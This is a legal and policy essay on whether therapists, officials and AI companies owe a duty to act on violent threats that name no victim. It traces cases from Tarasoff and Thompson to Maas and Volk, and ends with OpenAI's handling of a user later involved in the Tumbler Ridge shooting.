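# Acting on Threats That Name No Target: Courts, Threat Assessment, Schools and AI Providers

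## What a threat with no named target is

In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned a user over talk of gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the same user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026).

A threat with no named target is a statement of intent to commit serious violence, or a worrying fixation on such violence, that identifies no victim or place. For example, a patient might tell a therapist that he is going to kill someone but refuse to say whom, a student might write that people will die, or a chatbot user might spend weeks asking about massacres. Therapists, teachers and police officers have dealt with such people for decades, and American courts have debated since the 1970s what professionals who hear these threats owe to the people who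 may be in danger. Staff who review conversations at AI companies now face the same problem with users they have never met.

### A scale of target specificity

Threats differ in how precisely they identify the person in danger. The most precise threats include the person's name or a title that identifies them just as clearly. *The School Shooter*, Mary Ellen O'Toole's 2000 report for the FBI, gives an example in which the writer intends to shoot "the principal" at eight the next morning, when the principal is alone in the office.

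A less specific threat gives no name, but the listener can work out who is meant. The parents of Tatiana Tarasoff alleged that in August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist he would kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was "readily identifiable" as Tatiana, and in October he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California did not require a name. The judges wrote that it would sometimes be unreasonable to make a therapist question the patient or investigate, but that in other cases the therapist could identify the victim with "a moment's reflection".

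A threat against a small group is harder to classify. In 2008 Terrance Andrews, a psychiatric patient in Pittsburgh, repeatedly told hospital staff that he wanted to kill his "neighbor". He lived in a building of 40 apartments, and he killed Laura Maas, a student on his floor. Her mother sued, and the 2021 article *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Considers Neighbors to Be Identifiable Victims under Duty to Warn* describes how the judges split. The majority thought the building's residents were a narrow enough group for the staff to have identified. Justice Baer dissented, arguing that in a city a "neighbor" might live in the next building or further down the block.

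A threat can also identify a place without naming a person. In another of O'Toole's examples, a speaker announces a bomb in the school gym, so the listener knows which room to empty. Colorado's statute on therapists' liability, as published by FindLaw, covers threats against people "identifiable by their association with a specific location or entity". The legislature added those words in 2014, according to the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024).

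A threat against a class of people is less specific than a threat against a place. James F., a juvenile offender in the custody of Alameda County, California, had said that if released he would kill a young child living in the neighborhood, without indicating which one. This gave a rough location, but a neighborhood is too large to guard. The county sent him home to his mother on temporary leave, and within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The boy's parents sued, and in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) the Supreme Court of California called the boy one member of "a large amorphous public group of potential targets".

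The vaguest threats on the scale are against the public. Andrews made one of these too when, on a visit to the emergency room, he spoke of killing "the next-door neighbor and everyone", a threat against both a particular person and the public.

A threat has no named target when the speaker specifies only a class of people or the public. A fixation that never becomes a stated intention can't be placed on a scale of how specific the target is, which makes it the hardest case for anyone whose rules first require identifying who is in danger.

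### What else a speaker can leave out

The target is only one of the details that a threat may contain. O'Toole's list also includes the reason for the threat, the weapon and method, the date, time and place, and any preparations the speaker has already made. A threat can include some of these details and omit others. James F. specified neither victim nor weapon, but he said he would act after his release. Poddar tied his threat to someone's return home but gave no name. Detail alone does not show that a threat is dangerous. O'Toole imagined a student who promises to detonate hundreds of pounds of plutonium in the school auditorium at lunchtime the next day. The threat includes a time, place and weapon, but no high school student could carry it out.

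AI companies have had to learn to make the same distinction. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that the company had loosened its criteria for reporting users because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of planned violence yet still be dangerous.

A threat may also lack a stated intention. The National Association of School Psychologists (NASP) warns in its school guidance that many students who make a threat will never carry it out, while others who pose a real threat never make one. Making a threat means saying that one will do harm, whereas posing one means behaving in ways that move towards doing it. Langman (2017) writes in *School Threat Assessments* that a student who has made no direct threat to the intended victims may still be at risk of committing violence.

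O'Toole sorted threats into four kinds. A direct threat plainly states a specific act against a specific target, like the bomb in the gym. An indirect threat is vague and tentative, and suggests that violence could happen without saying that it will. Her example is "If I wanted to, I could kill everyone at this school!" A veiled threat strongly hints at violence but leaves the hearer to supply the meaning, as in "We would be better off without you around anymore". A conditional threat, common in extortion, promises violence unless someone meets a demand, for example to set off a bomb in the school unless paid a million dollars.

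The scheme is still in use, and the NASP guidance repeats it, but it fits threats with no named target badly. It treats how firmly a speaker states an intention and how exactly the speaker identifies a victim as one thing. Her indirect example is tentative but names a place, and her veiled example is aimed at one person, the "you" who hears it. If a man says, without any "if", that he is going to kill people next week, his threat isn't direct, because it has no specific target, and it isn't hedged like an indirect one. Anyone assessing him does better to grade the intention and the target separately.

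### Why a missing target matters

When the victim is known, the simplest protective step is a phone call. When the place is known, a school can lock its doors or post an officer. When the listener knows neither, the only option left is to deal with the speaker. The judges in the James F. case considered the alternatives and thought they would do little good. They reasoned that parents in the area, if warned, would take precautions they already took, such as locking doors and teaching children to beware of strangers. Warning the police would help only if officers then went door to door, or escorted either the offender or all his possible victims around the clock.

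The police may also lack grounds to act. Even in Poddar's case, where the victim was easy to identify and a psychologist had asked for his confinement, the campus officers who took him into custody found him rational and released him once he promised to stay away from Tatiana. An officer who has only a remark about "people" has no intended victim to interview, no premises to watch, and perhaps no evidence of a crime.

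Vagueness in a threat may suggest lower risk, but it doesn't show that the speaker is harmless. O'Toole put vague and indirect threats in her lowest category of risk, reasoning that someone who gives no details may not have thought the act through and may only be "blowing off steam". She reported that in the experience of the FBI center where she worked, the more direct and detailed a threat is, the more serious the risk that the person will act on it. This is evidence from practitioners' experience, and she called for more empirical research. She also wrote that most people who make threats are unlikely to carry them out, but that someone must evaluate every threat, and that a low rating can rise once the assessor learns who the speaker is.

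The cases of James F. and Andrews show why the condition is there. Each killed someone who fitted a description he had given in advance. The people responsible for him had thought the description too vague to act on, or had not acted for other reasons. Two such cases cannot show how often vague threats end in killing, because they came to court only after someone had died. The judges in *Tarasoff* accepted that patients in therapy voice many threats of violence and carry out few. But the two cases do show that vague words do not always mean a vague plan. Someone who has picked a school and a date may keep both from a therapist, and has even less reason to type them into a chatbot.

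### Three separate questions

Anyone who takes such a remark seriously faces three questions that are easy to confuse: whether they must act, whether they may disclose what they heard, and which action is proportionate to the danger.

Under the common law, the judge-made law that American states inherited from England, people generally have no duty to control another person's conduct or to warn those it endangers. In *Tarasoff*, the Supreme Court of California called this rule morally questionable and said it survives because it is hard to draft a workable alternative for situations in which fifty bystanders might all fail to help. Courts have made exceptions for a special relationship, a tie that makes one party legally responsible for guarding against the other's violence. The court held that a therapist's tie to a patient is enough, even if the therapist has never met the victim. The police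 officers who released Poddar had no such tie to him or to Tatiana, so they owed her no duty.

A special relationship creates a duty to protect, which is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent someone else's violence. In *Tarasoff*, the duty arose once the therapist concluded, or by professional standards should have concluded, that the patient was seriously dangerous. A duty to warn is one form of this duty, since a warning is one of the steps a therapist might reasonably take. Whether a company that runs a chatbot has a comparable relationship with its users is disputed. In April 2026, families from Tumbler Ridge filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging among other things that the company was negligent in not reporting the shooter (Michigan Public, 2026).

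Many versions of the duty also require imminence, meaning that the violence is expected soon. Colorado's statute exposes a therapist to liability only after a patient has communicated "a serious threat of imminent physical violence". Pennsylvania's courts require a threat that is "specific and immediate". A threat can be imminent without naming a target, but a speaker who names nobody often gives no date either, and the threat then meets neither requirement. Violence can still follow after a delay. About two months passed between Poddar's disclosure and the killing, and about eight between the ban on the Tumbler Ridge account and the shooting.

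The second question is whether one may disclose. California already had a statute that lifted the confidentiality of therapy when a therapist reasonably believed that a patient was dangerous and that disclosure was necessary to prevent the harm. Fleming and Maximov, the law professors whom the *Tarasoff* court quoted on this point, wrote that the statute gave therapists a right to speak but did not oblige them to. An AI company can likewise be free to report a user without having a duty to. A referral is the provider's own decision to report a user to the police, as opposed to handing over records when the police demand them. It is also distinct from a ban. In O'Leary's account of OpenAI's procedure, an automated system picks out an account, and human reviewers then decide whether the user broke the rules and whether the case should go to the police. In June 2025 the reviewers decided that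 the user had broken the rules but that the case should not go to the police, because they had not found "credible and imminent planning".

The last issue is proportion. The *Tarasoff* judges wanted a therapist to disclose only what was necessary, discreetly, and with as much regard for the patient's privacy as the danger allowed. They noted that warning the victim would in many cases intrude on the patient far less than committing him to a hospital. When there is no victim to warn, that milder option disappears, and the court in the James F. case took its absence as a reason to find no duty. Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented from the 5–2 decision. He argued that the court had confused whether the county owed care to the neighborhood's children with whether warning a particular family was a sensible way to provide it. The county could have told the mother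 what her son had said, so that she could watch him and keep him from being alone with small children.

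## The rule that a victim must be identifiable

In the James F. case, the majority and Justice Tobriner, who had written *Tarasoff* four years earlier, both claimed to be following that decision. Tobriner thought it protected any foreseeable victim, meaning anyone a reasonable professional would expect to be in danger. The majority thought it protected only an identifiable victim, meaning someone whose identity the professional could readily work out beforehand.

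### What the court decided in *Tarasoff*

The Supreme Court of California did not decide whether Poddar's therapists had been negligent. The trial judge had dismissed the parents' suit before hearing any evidence, so the justices had to assume the parents' account was true and decide whether the law offered them a remedy. In that account, the psychologist, Lawrence Moore, decided to have Poddar committed for observation, and two psychiatrists agreed. Moore told the campus police and wrote to their chief for help. After the officers released Poddar, the head of psychiatry, Harvey Powelson, asked the police to return the letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's therapy notes, and ruled out any attempt to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tatiana's parents. Before the killing, Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home.

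A California statute shielded public employees from suits over decisions about confining the mentally ill, so the parents could not recover for the hospital's failure to confine Poddar. They could still pursue their claim that the therapists should have warned someone.

The justices began with the general principle that people owe care to everyone whom their conduct foreseeably endangers. To show that the therapists' special relationship with Poddar was enough to create a duty to Tatiana, they cited cases that held doctors liable to people who caught a disease from a patient because the doctor had failed to diagnose it or warn the family. They also relied on a federal case from North Dakota, in which the Veterans Administration had sent a mental patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about his background. The farmer let him come and go as he liked, and the patient borrowed a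 car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. The court held the government liable for her death.

Reasonable care might mean warning the victim or someone likely to tell the victim, notifying the police, or taking other steps, depending on the case. The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and usually predict too much of it. The justices replied that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that hindsight alone cannot prove negligence. They accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings and called this "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because, on the parents' account, Moore had predicted the killing. He would not have let anyone sue a therapist for failing to predict violence.

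The therapists also argued that they should have to warn only when they knew who the victim was. In the footnote about "a moment's reflection", the court declined to set a fixed rule and said the matter depended on the circumstances of each case. The footnote concerns how much effort a therapist must make to identify the victim. It does not cover a threat for which no amount of reflection would produce a name, and the justices had no reason to consider one, since Tatiana was easy to identify. They wrote of a duty to protect "the intended victim" in one passage and "the foreseeable victim" in another, but the difference did not matter in her case.

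### Why the *Thompson* majority found no duty

Whether the victim was identifiable mattered in the case of Jonathan Thompson, a five-year-old whom James F. killed in the garage of James's mother's home. Jonathan's parents alleged that James was nearly 18 and had been confined for the previous 18 months, and that the county knew he was likely to sexually assault young children if released and had threatened to kill one. As in *Tarasoff*, the Supreme Court of California decided the case on the allegations alone.

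The parents objected to James's release, the choice of his mother as custodian, the county's failure to supervise her, and its failure to warn anyone about the threat. The court held that state law gave the county immunity on everything except the failure to warn. So here too the judges did not decide the question of custody, and had to decide only whether the county should have warned anyone.

Justice Richardson, writing for the majority, said that an intended victim need not be named but must be "readily identifiable", and cited the *Tarasoff* footnote. The phrase comes from the *Tarasoff* opinion's summary of the parents' complaint, where it describes Tatiana, and does not appear in the footnote. Richardson turned a fact about that case into a condition of the duty, so the condition depends on the policy reasons he gave for it.

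He began with the number of people the rule would affect. California had about 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and nationally a quarter of parolees failed within two years. The legislature had kept these programs despite the risk, so in his view the public had to bear it. He also quoted a law student's calculation that most of the people identified by even a very accurate test for future killers would be harmless.

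He then considered the possible warnings one at a time. If agencies announced every release of an offender who had a violent history and had once made a general threat, the public would hear so many warnings that it would stop paying attention. The police had no legal duty to act on a warning, so requiring agencies to warn them would mostly give them more files to maintain. Probation departments did not have time to warn the parents of every small child near a released offender. They employed about 18,000 people, more than a quarter of them part-time or volunteers. Such warnings would also stigmatize the offender, and officials who had to issue them might release fewer people, which would defeat the purpose of the programs.

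Richardson doubted that James's mother would tell the neighbors her son was a danger to their children. He rejected the idea that she might have prevented the killing by watching James more closely as "attenuated conjecture". He thought that only minute-by-minute supervision would have worked, and that temporary leave was never meant to involve that. He concluded that the county might owe a warning if an offender threatened a named or readily identifiable victim, or a group of victims "who can be effectively warned of the danger".

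### Tobriner's answer

Mosk joined Tobriner's dissent, although in *Tarasoff* he had doubted that the therapists needed to do more than notify the police. Tobriner distinguished whether the county owed care from which precaution was sensible, and he supported the distinction with examples from his own earlier opinion. A doctor who prescribes a drug that makes driving dangerous must warn the patient, and it would be "absurd" to limit that duty to pedestrians whom the doctor could identify in advance. In the North Dakota case, the government was at fault for not telling the farmer to watch the patient closely. The farmer, like James's mother, was not in danger himself.

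The court had already held, in *Johnson v. State of California* (1968), that the state should have warned a foster mother before placing a youth with a history of violence in her home, where he attacked her. Richardson, for the majority, distinguished the case on the ground that the foster mother was both the person who needed the information and the person at risk. Tobriner read *Johnson* as settling that the county's immunity covered the basic decision to release or place someone but not carelessness in carrying it out. The legislature had not changed that rule in 12 years, and Tobriner had heard no complaint that it endangered parole.

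He also thought the law student's calculation was irrelevant because it concerned locking people up. If unreliable prediction were enough reason to stay silent, he added, *Tarasoff* itself would be wrong. He conceded in a footnote that constant warnings to the general public might turn people against parole, but thought this was no reason not to tell the person taking James home about the threat.

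### Which side was right about what

The majority has the better argument about warning strangers. Neighborhood-wide notices do lasting harm to the people they describe, most of whom will never attack anyone, and an agency would have no natural point at which to stop issuing them. But Richardson exaggerated the difficulty by counting everyone on probation. The relevant group was offenders who had threatened to kill a particular sort of person in a particular area, and he did not estimate its size. A warning about James would also have been more useful than he suggested, because parents who know which boy on their street has threatened to kill a child can do more than lock their doors.

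The arguments about notifying the police are more evenly balanced. Officers may choose to act on information even when no law requires it, and the *Tarasoff* court had listed notifying the police among the reasonable steps a therapist might take. But Moore did notify the police, and they let Poddar go.

Tobriner is right about the mother. Telling her would have taken one conversation with someone the county was already dealing with, and it would have stigmatized James far less than a notice to the neighbors. Whether she would then have prevented the killing is a question of causation for a jury to decide on evidence, but the majority decided it before any evidence was heard. The majority's best reply is that a suit over the failure to warn her would let the victim's parents recover indirectly for a release that the law protected from liability. But a county can decide to release someone and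 still tell the person who takes him in what he has threatened to do.

The majority's rule still has a practical advantage, because a therapist or official can apply it before anything has happened, whereas a jury deciding what was foreseeable already knows that a child is dead. Schopp (1991), in *The Psychotherapist's Duty to Protect the Public*, compared *Thompson* with the American decisions that followed it and found a pattern that partly supports both opinions. Courts that required an identifiable victim were mostly dealing with a failure to warn, and a warning needs a recipient. Courts generally did not require one when the failure was in keeping a patient in custody, because custody also protects people nobody can name in advance. Schopp also noted that *Thompson* was narrow, since it concerned a public agency running a release program on the legislature's orders.

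### John Hinckley's psychiatrist

Other courts applied the rule beyond those limits. On March 30, 1981, John Hinckley tried to assassinate President Reagan and also shot press secretary James Brady, Secret Service agent Timothy McCarthy, and police officer Thomas Delahanty. The three men sued John Hopper, the Colorado psychiatrist who had treated Hinckley as an outpatient for the five months before the shooting.

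According to the three men's complaint, Hinckley's parents had brought him to Hopper after an apparent suicide attempt. Hopper decided that he was not seriously ill and prescribed Valium and biofeedback. The parents later suggested hospitalizing him, but Hopper advised against it and recommended that Hinckley be living on his own by the end of March. The men alleged that a more careful interview would have revealed that Hinckley identified with the assassin in the film *Taxi Driver*, collected books on political assassination and practiced with guns.

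The federal District Court of Colorado (1983) dismissed the suit. The judge assumed for the ruling that Hopper's treatment was substandard, and accepted that his relationship with Hinckley created some duties to third parties. But he held that they did not extend to the men who were shot, because Hinckley had never threatened Reagan or anybody else. Without specific threats, he wrote, the chance that a patient will hurt someone is "vague, speculative, and a matter of conjecture". He thought a broader duty would make therapists answerable for almost anything their patients did, and that a rule of "specific threats to specific victims" was a workable and fair limit.

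This rule is stricter than the one in *Thompson*. James F. had made a threat, and the question was whether it pointed to anyone in particular. Hinckley had a fixation but had stated no intention to harm anyone, and the Colorado judge treated the absence of a threat as proof that nobody could have foreseen the violence. He cited no evidence for this, and it is doubtful as a general claim, since people can be dangerous without making threats. Brady and the other plaintiffs had tried to avoid the problem by separating two duties, one to warn when a patient threatens someone specific and another to control a patient whenever violence is foreseeable. The judge applied the same limit to both. Schopp found that, among the decisions he compared, only this one gave so much weight to a specific threat.

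The court's result is easier to defend than its reasoning. Hopper did not know about the guns or the books, and Colorado allowed involuntary commitment only on clear and convincing evidence that a patient was dangerous or gravely disabled. A jury applying Tobriner's approach might well have cleared him too.

The appeal added little authority. The Tenth Circuit asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether a psychiatrist's duty depended on specific threats to identifiable victims, but the state court declined to answer. In *Brady v. Hopper* (1984), the Tenth Circuit then deferred to the trial judge's reading of unsettled Colorado law and upheld the dismissal because it could not call that reading clearly wrong. Five years later, in *Perreira v. State*, the Colorado Supreme Court held that a psychiatrist who is considering releasing an involuntarily committed patient must evaluate the danger and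 use the power to seek longer confinement to protect the public. As Schopp explains, the court limited this duty to committed patients, so it left cases like Hinckley's unresolved.

### The rule in California's Civil Code

California's legislature wrote the identifiable-victim rule into a statute that took effect in 1986. Section 43.92, as it appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, protects psychotherapists from suits for failing to predict a patient's violence or to protect people from it. A therapist loses this protection once a patient has seriously threatened, in what he tells the therapist, to physically harm one or more "reasonably identifiable" people. The therapist can then meet the duty to protect by making reasonable efforts to pass the threat on to the victim and to a law enforcement agency.

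California's statute changed what triggers the duty. Felthous (2006), in *Warning a Potential Victim of a Person's Dangerousness*, points out that under *Tarasoff* the duty came from the therapist's assessment that the patient was dangerous, with or without a spoken threat. In *Jablonski v. United States* (1983), for example, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a hospital although the patient had never expressly threatened the woman he killed. The statute requires a communicated threat, and how seriously the patient meant it matters more than any assessment of risk. Legislators changed the bill's wording from "actual" threat to "serious" threat after the state's attorney general objected that "actual" might exclude credible conditional threats.

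Under this section, a California therapist who correctly concludes that a patient is going to attack a crowd somewhere, and does nothing, is immune from a suit for damages. The therapist is still free to act, and California's older exception to confidentiality for dangerous patients does not require an identifiable victim.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1134* (2012) changed the name of the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect" and stated that no other change was intended. That amendment is still the most recent in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code* for 2026. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat* (2025), requires a plaintiff to prove seven elements, including that the victim was reasonably identifiable. California's appeal courts have been more flexible about who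 reports the threat. *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004) allowed it to reach the therapist through a member of the patient's immediate family.

The section applies only to psychotherapists. OpenAI has asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it does not have even a therapist's duty to warn a "readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

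### The women on the seventh floor

The statute does not define "reasonably identifiable". In *Barry v. Turek* (1990), three judges of the California Court of Appeal disagreed about whether the phrase could describe the women who worked on one floor of a hospital. Bismillah Jan, an Afghan aged 17 or 18 with severe war injuries to his head and neck, had come to St. Mary's Hospital in San Francisco for reconstructive surgery. He spoke no English and wandered freely around the seventh floor, where he followed nurses, grabbed them and tried to kiss them. Peter Turek, the psychiatrist treating him, told him to stop. On June 6, 1986, Jan pinned Margaret Barry, an office manager on the floor, against a wall and sexually assaulted her, and she sued Turek.

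Jan had threatened nobody in words, so only his behavior could indicate the next victim. Two of the judges thought his behavior made any woman who worked full-time on the seventh floor reasonably identifiable, because he had pursued whichever women were within reach. They distinguished *Thompson* on practical grounds. Someone could have warned the women on one floor easily, discreetly and without causing panic, whereas Alameda County would have had to alert a whole neighborhood.

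Justice Benson disagreed, writing that nothing in the record confined Jan to the seventh floor and that a large city hospital is full of women who don't work on any particular floor, including patients, visitors, volunteers, cleaners and food handlers. Turek would have had to warn all of them, which Benson considered impossible. He saw them as the same kind of "large amorphous public group" that the Supreme Court had described in *Thompson*. The majority replied that Barry needed only to belong to a group that Turek could have identified, even if Jan might also have attacked women outside it.

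The majority's reply is sound, because a warning that reaches some of the people in danger is worth giving even if it can't reach everyone. It also fits Richardson's formula in *Thompson*, which allowed for a group that officials could effectively warn. But the reply carries limited legal weight because the case didn't depend on it. All three judges agreed that Jan's earlier conduct did not amount to a serious threat of violence, so Turek won anyway, and Benson pointed out that his colleagues' discussion of the seventh floor was unnecessary to the result.

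Their reasoning also makes *Thompson* harder to defend. If a group is identifiable when a discreet warning could reach it with little effort, then identifiability depends on how many people someone would have to warn. James F. was going to one known address, and the boy he killed lived a few doors from it. There may have been no more families with small children on that stretch of street than women working on the seventh floor of St. Mary's.

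## Courts and legislatures that protect groups, places and the wider public

The three judges in *Barry v. Turek* disagreed about the seventh floor, but the answer did not affect who won. Thirty years later, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania faced a similar question about the fourth floor of an apartment building, and its answer determined whether a dead woman's mother could take her case to a jury.

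### The twenty people on Terrance Andrews's floor

Andrews, the patient who had threatened his "neighbor", lived in supervised housing until January 2008, when the Pittsburgh clinic treating him helped him move into Hampshire Hall, which had about 80 residents, some 20 of them on his floor. According to Justice Dougherty's opinion in *Maas v. UPMC* (2020), Andrews coped badly and kept asking to go back to a home with staff on site. He quarreled with the neighbors, and one woman's boyfriend hit him with a baseball bat. For five months he told clinicians that he wanted to kill a neighbor, sometimes the one who knocked on his door in the middle of the night.

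On May 9 Andrews went to the emergency department with a plan to stab the neighbor with scissors, and staff let him leave. He came back within a day and spent a short time in the hospital voluntarily. On May 25 he asked for admission again, saying he was hearing voices and had not taken his medication for three weeks. A case manager talked him out of it and sent him home with a promise of supervised housing within 36 hours. Four days later he stabbed a 19-year-old student to death with scissors in her apartment, five doors from his own. Staff had warned nobody in the building. They testified that they routinely asked homicidal patients to name their intended victim and that Andrews never did.

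The student was Lisa Maas. *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Considers Neighbors to Be Identifiable Victims*, the 2021 commentary on the case, calls her Laura, the name of her mother, who brought the suit.

Her claim depended on *Emerich v. Philadelphia Center for Human Development* (1998), in which Pennsylvania's justices first recognized a therapist's duty to warn. A patient had told his therapist that he was going to kill his former girlfriend, Teresa Hausler. The therapist told her to stay away from him, but she went to him anyway, and he shot her. The court held that the therapist had owed her a warning and had given it. It limited the duty to a "specific and immediate threat" of serious injury to someone "specifically identified or readily identifiable", and it repeated the concern in *Thompson* that warnings to the general public would be too numerous to help anyone. It left open whether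 therapists also owed a broader duty to protect. In a paper of the same name, the psychiatrist Robert Wettstein wrote that the ruling left "much to be desired" for clinicians managing potentially violent patients.

Dougherty extended the reasoning about Hausler, whom the patient had named, to Maas, who had not been named. The clinic accepted that a victim could be identifiable without a name and that a group could be identifiable too. The *Emerich* court had relied on the state psychology board's code of ethics, which speaks of a threat to a "person or group of people". The dispute was therefore about what Andrews meant by "neighbor". The clinic argued that he might have meant anyone on the block. Dougherty answered that the staff knew that living in Hampshire Hall distressed Andrews, knew about the knocking, and could have worked out on "a moment's reflection", the phrase from *Tarasoff*,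 that he meant people in his building. Dougherty called these residents "a smaller, finite, and relatively homogenous group united by a common circumstance". The lower appeal court had noted that the building's management could have supplied the names of the fourth-floor residents, and that someone could have knocked on their doors without the names.

Justice Baer's dissent in *Maas* (2020) accepted that groups can be identifiable and said he would have agreed with the majority if Andrews had threatened his floor or his building. But Andrews had also spoken of killing his brother, a friend, and anyone who annoyed him, and had once threatened to "go across the street and kill someone". Baer pointed out that "neighbor" would have described a victim elsewhere in Oakland, the surrounding part of the city with about 22,000 residents, just as well. He also thought the word covered a wider class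 than the young children of the neighborhood in *Thompson*.

Baer's best evidence was that the judges who disagreed with him also disagreed with each other about who was in the group. The trial court and the first appeal court took it to be the fourth floor, while the majority took it to be the whole building, and a case manager deciding whom to call would have had no ruling to consult. Yet both groups included Lisa Maas, and warning the 20 people who belonged to both would have taken little effort. Dougherty's reasoning is weaker on another point. Andrews's most precise threats were against his next-door neighbor, so a clinician who followed his words closely would have warned the people in the adjoining apartments but not Maas, whom he killed. Dougherty also said very little about whether threats that a man had been repeating for five months were "immediate".

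The court voted 3–2, with two justices not taking part, and decided only that the case could go to trial. The 2021 commentary objected that the ruling left unclear whether psychiatrists must call the building manager, every resident or people further away, and that Andrews could hardly have gone on living in Hampshire Hall once 40 households knew about his threats. Losing one's home can make a disturbed person more dangerous, so this is a serious drawback of warning groups. It matters less in Andrews's case because he had been asking to leave since he arrived. Admitting him on May 25, or moving him sooner, would have protected the whole building without anyone having to decide what "neighbor" meant. But Pennsylvania recognized only a duty to warn, so his victim's mother had to argue about who should have received a warning.

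### Colorado's rule for places

Colorado's legislature extended its rule on reporting patients' threats to cover places as well as people after James Holmes killed 12 people at a midnight film showing in Aurora on July 20, 2012. According to The Colorado Independent's *After Aurora, therapists to report on threats to place*, the bill's sponsor, state representative Jovan Melton, said that a therapist whose patient threatened "my neighbor Bob" had to notify Bob and the police, but that if the patient threatened a whole cinema or school, "there is little I can do". Lawmakers also said that if Holmes had threatened a location, his therapist might have been unable to report it, Sentinel Colorado reported.

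The act took effect on April 7, 2014. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Mental Health Duty to Warn Target Entities* (2014) explains that when a patient threatens a "specific location or entity", the warning goes to whoever is responsible for the place. This deals with the difficulty that divided the judges in *Barry* and *Maas*. Nobody can list in advance the people who will be in a cinema on Friday night, but one call to the manager can protect all of them. NASW Colorado's *Danger to Self/Others & Duty to Warn* advises social workers to contact the people under threat immediately and call 911.

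When a patient threatens only "a school", no particular principal is responsible for it, so the therapist has nobody to call under the act, and Colorado's immunity from civil suits still applies. The same is true of a threat to "a mall", "a church" or "a crowd". Melton's example was ambiguous, because "a movie theater" can mean the one across the street or any theater. Context may sometimes identify the target, as it did in *Maas*. A 16-year-old who complains every week about his classmates and then says he is going to shoot up "a school" has probably identified one, but a 30-year-old who says the same thing probably hasn't.

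Colorado's lawmakers adopted the new wording in response to an attack on a place, but it might not have covered Holmes himself, because he had not named a place. Lynne Fenton, the psychiatrist who treated him at the University of Colorado, testified at his 2015 trial that he had told her of frequent thoughts of killing people but had not revealed a target or a plan. She alerted the campus police.

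### Anyone the patient might foreseeably harm

A few courts dropped the requirement of an identifiable victim. The earliest of the main decisions was *Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1980), from a federal court in Nebraska. A man who had been attending psychiatric day care with the Veterans Administration bought a shotgun from Sears and fired it into a crowded nightclub. The judge held that the man's therapists could owe a duty to anyone foreseeably endangered by negligent care, even if they could not have identified that person beforehand.

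Washington's highest court followed this reasoning in *Petersen v. State* (1983). Five days after his release from an involuntary commitment at a state hospital, a patient ran a red light and injured Cynthia Petersen, a stranger. His psychiatrist knew that he used drugs and often failed to take his medication, but had not sought to keep him longer. The court expressly declined to narrow *Tarasoff* as California had done in *Thompson*. In Wisconsin, *Schuster v. Altenberg* (1988) also arose from a car crash, which killed the patient, who was driving, and badly injured a relative riding with her. The Wisconsin court extended the therapist's duty to the public at large.

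These three cases are less about vague threats than their holdings suggest. Two concern dangerous driving, and none of the results depended on a patient saying he would kill somebody. The cases matter here because they moved attention from the victim to the treatment. A court can decide whether a psychiatrist should have extended a commitment or changed a prescription without knowing who was going to be hurt.

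The fullest statement of that approach is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). The Spokane psychiatrist Howard Ashby treated Jan DeMeerleer, who had bipolar disorder, as an outpatient for nine years. At the start, DeMeerleer wrote that he would prefer to "psychotically depopulate the world", and his wife reported that he dreamed of shooting sprees. After their divorce, he fantasized about revenge. In 2005, when someone vandalized his truck, he took two loaded guns to the spot and waited for the culprits, and his family removed the guns from his home. His mother told Ashby that his thoughts had turned from suicide to homicide. At his last appointment, in April 2010, DeMeerleer mentioned intrusive thoughts of suicide but said he would not act on them. Ashby noted that it was "not a real clinical problem but we will keep an eye on it" and continued the medication. In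 July, after his fiancée, Rebecca Schiering, left him for good, DeMeerleer shot and killed her and her nine-year-old son Philip, tried to cut the throat of another son, and killed himself.

He had never threatened any of them in Ashby's hearing. Ashby argued that he could only have sought commitment or given a warning, and that the law required neither, because state law gave him immunity for not seeking commitment and he knew of no threat against an identifiable person. The majority thought that these two options left out most of what a psychiatrist does. It held that a clinician who has a continuing relationship with a patient must use reasonable care, by the standards of the profession, to protect that patient's foreseeable victims. Depending on the circumstances, that care might mean appropriate treatment, a warning, an attempt to persuade the patient to enter a hospital, or an application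 for commitment. The warning could go to parents or the police instead of the victim. The judges also mentioned checking more closely whether a patient is taking medication and involving the family more.

The duty also covers the questions a clinician asks. James Knoll, a forensic psychiatrist who gave evidence for the victims' family, said that Ashby had relied on what DeMeerleer chose to report, and should have asked more about his suicidal thoughts and arranged follow-up appointments. He said that suicidal patients often reveal homicidal thoughts when someone asks. The court held that a jury should decide whether the killings were foreseeable. In *Maas*, by contrast, the justices said that nobody had imposed a duty to "interrogate" patients. James Brady and others shot by John Hinckley had made an argument like Knoll's in Colorado and lost without a trial, but in Washington they would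 have had a reasonable chance of reaching a jury.

Justice Wiggins, dissenting in *Volk*, thought that nobody should have a duty to control a person they have no power to control, and that Ashby had no such power over an outpatient who could stop coming whenever he liked. The majority answered that a defendant's duty extends only as far as the control available, and that a psychiatrist has some. This seems right up to a point, since Ashby could not have made DeMeerleer take his pills but could have booked another appointment. Wiggins was more persuasive in arguing that the police could do little with an alert that identified no clear target or imminent threat.

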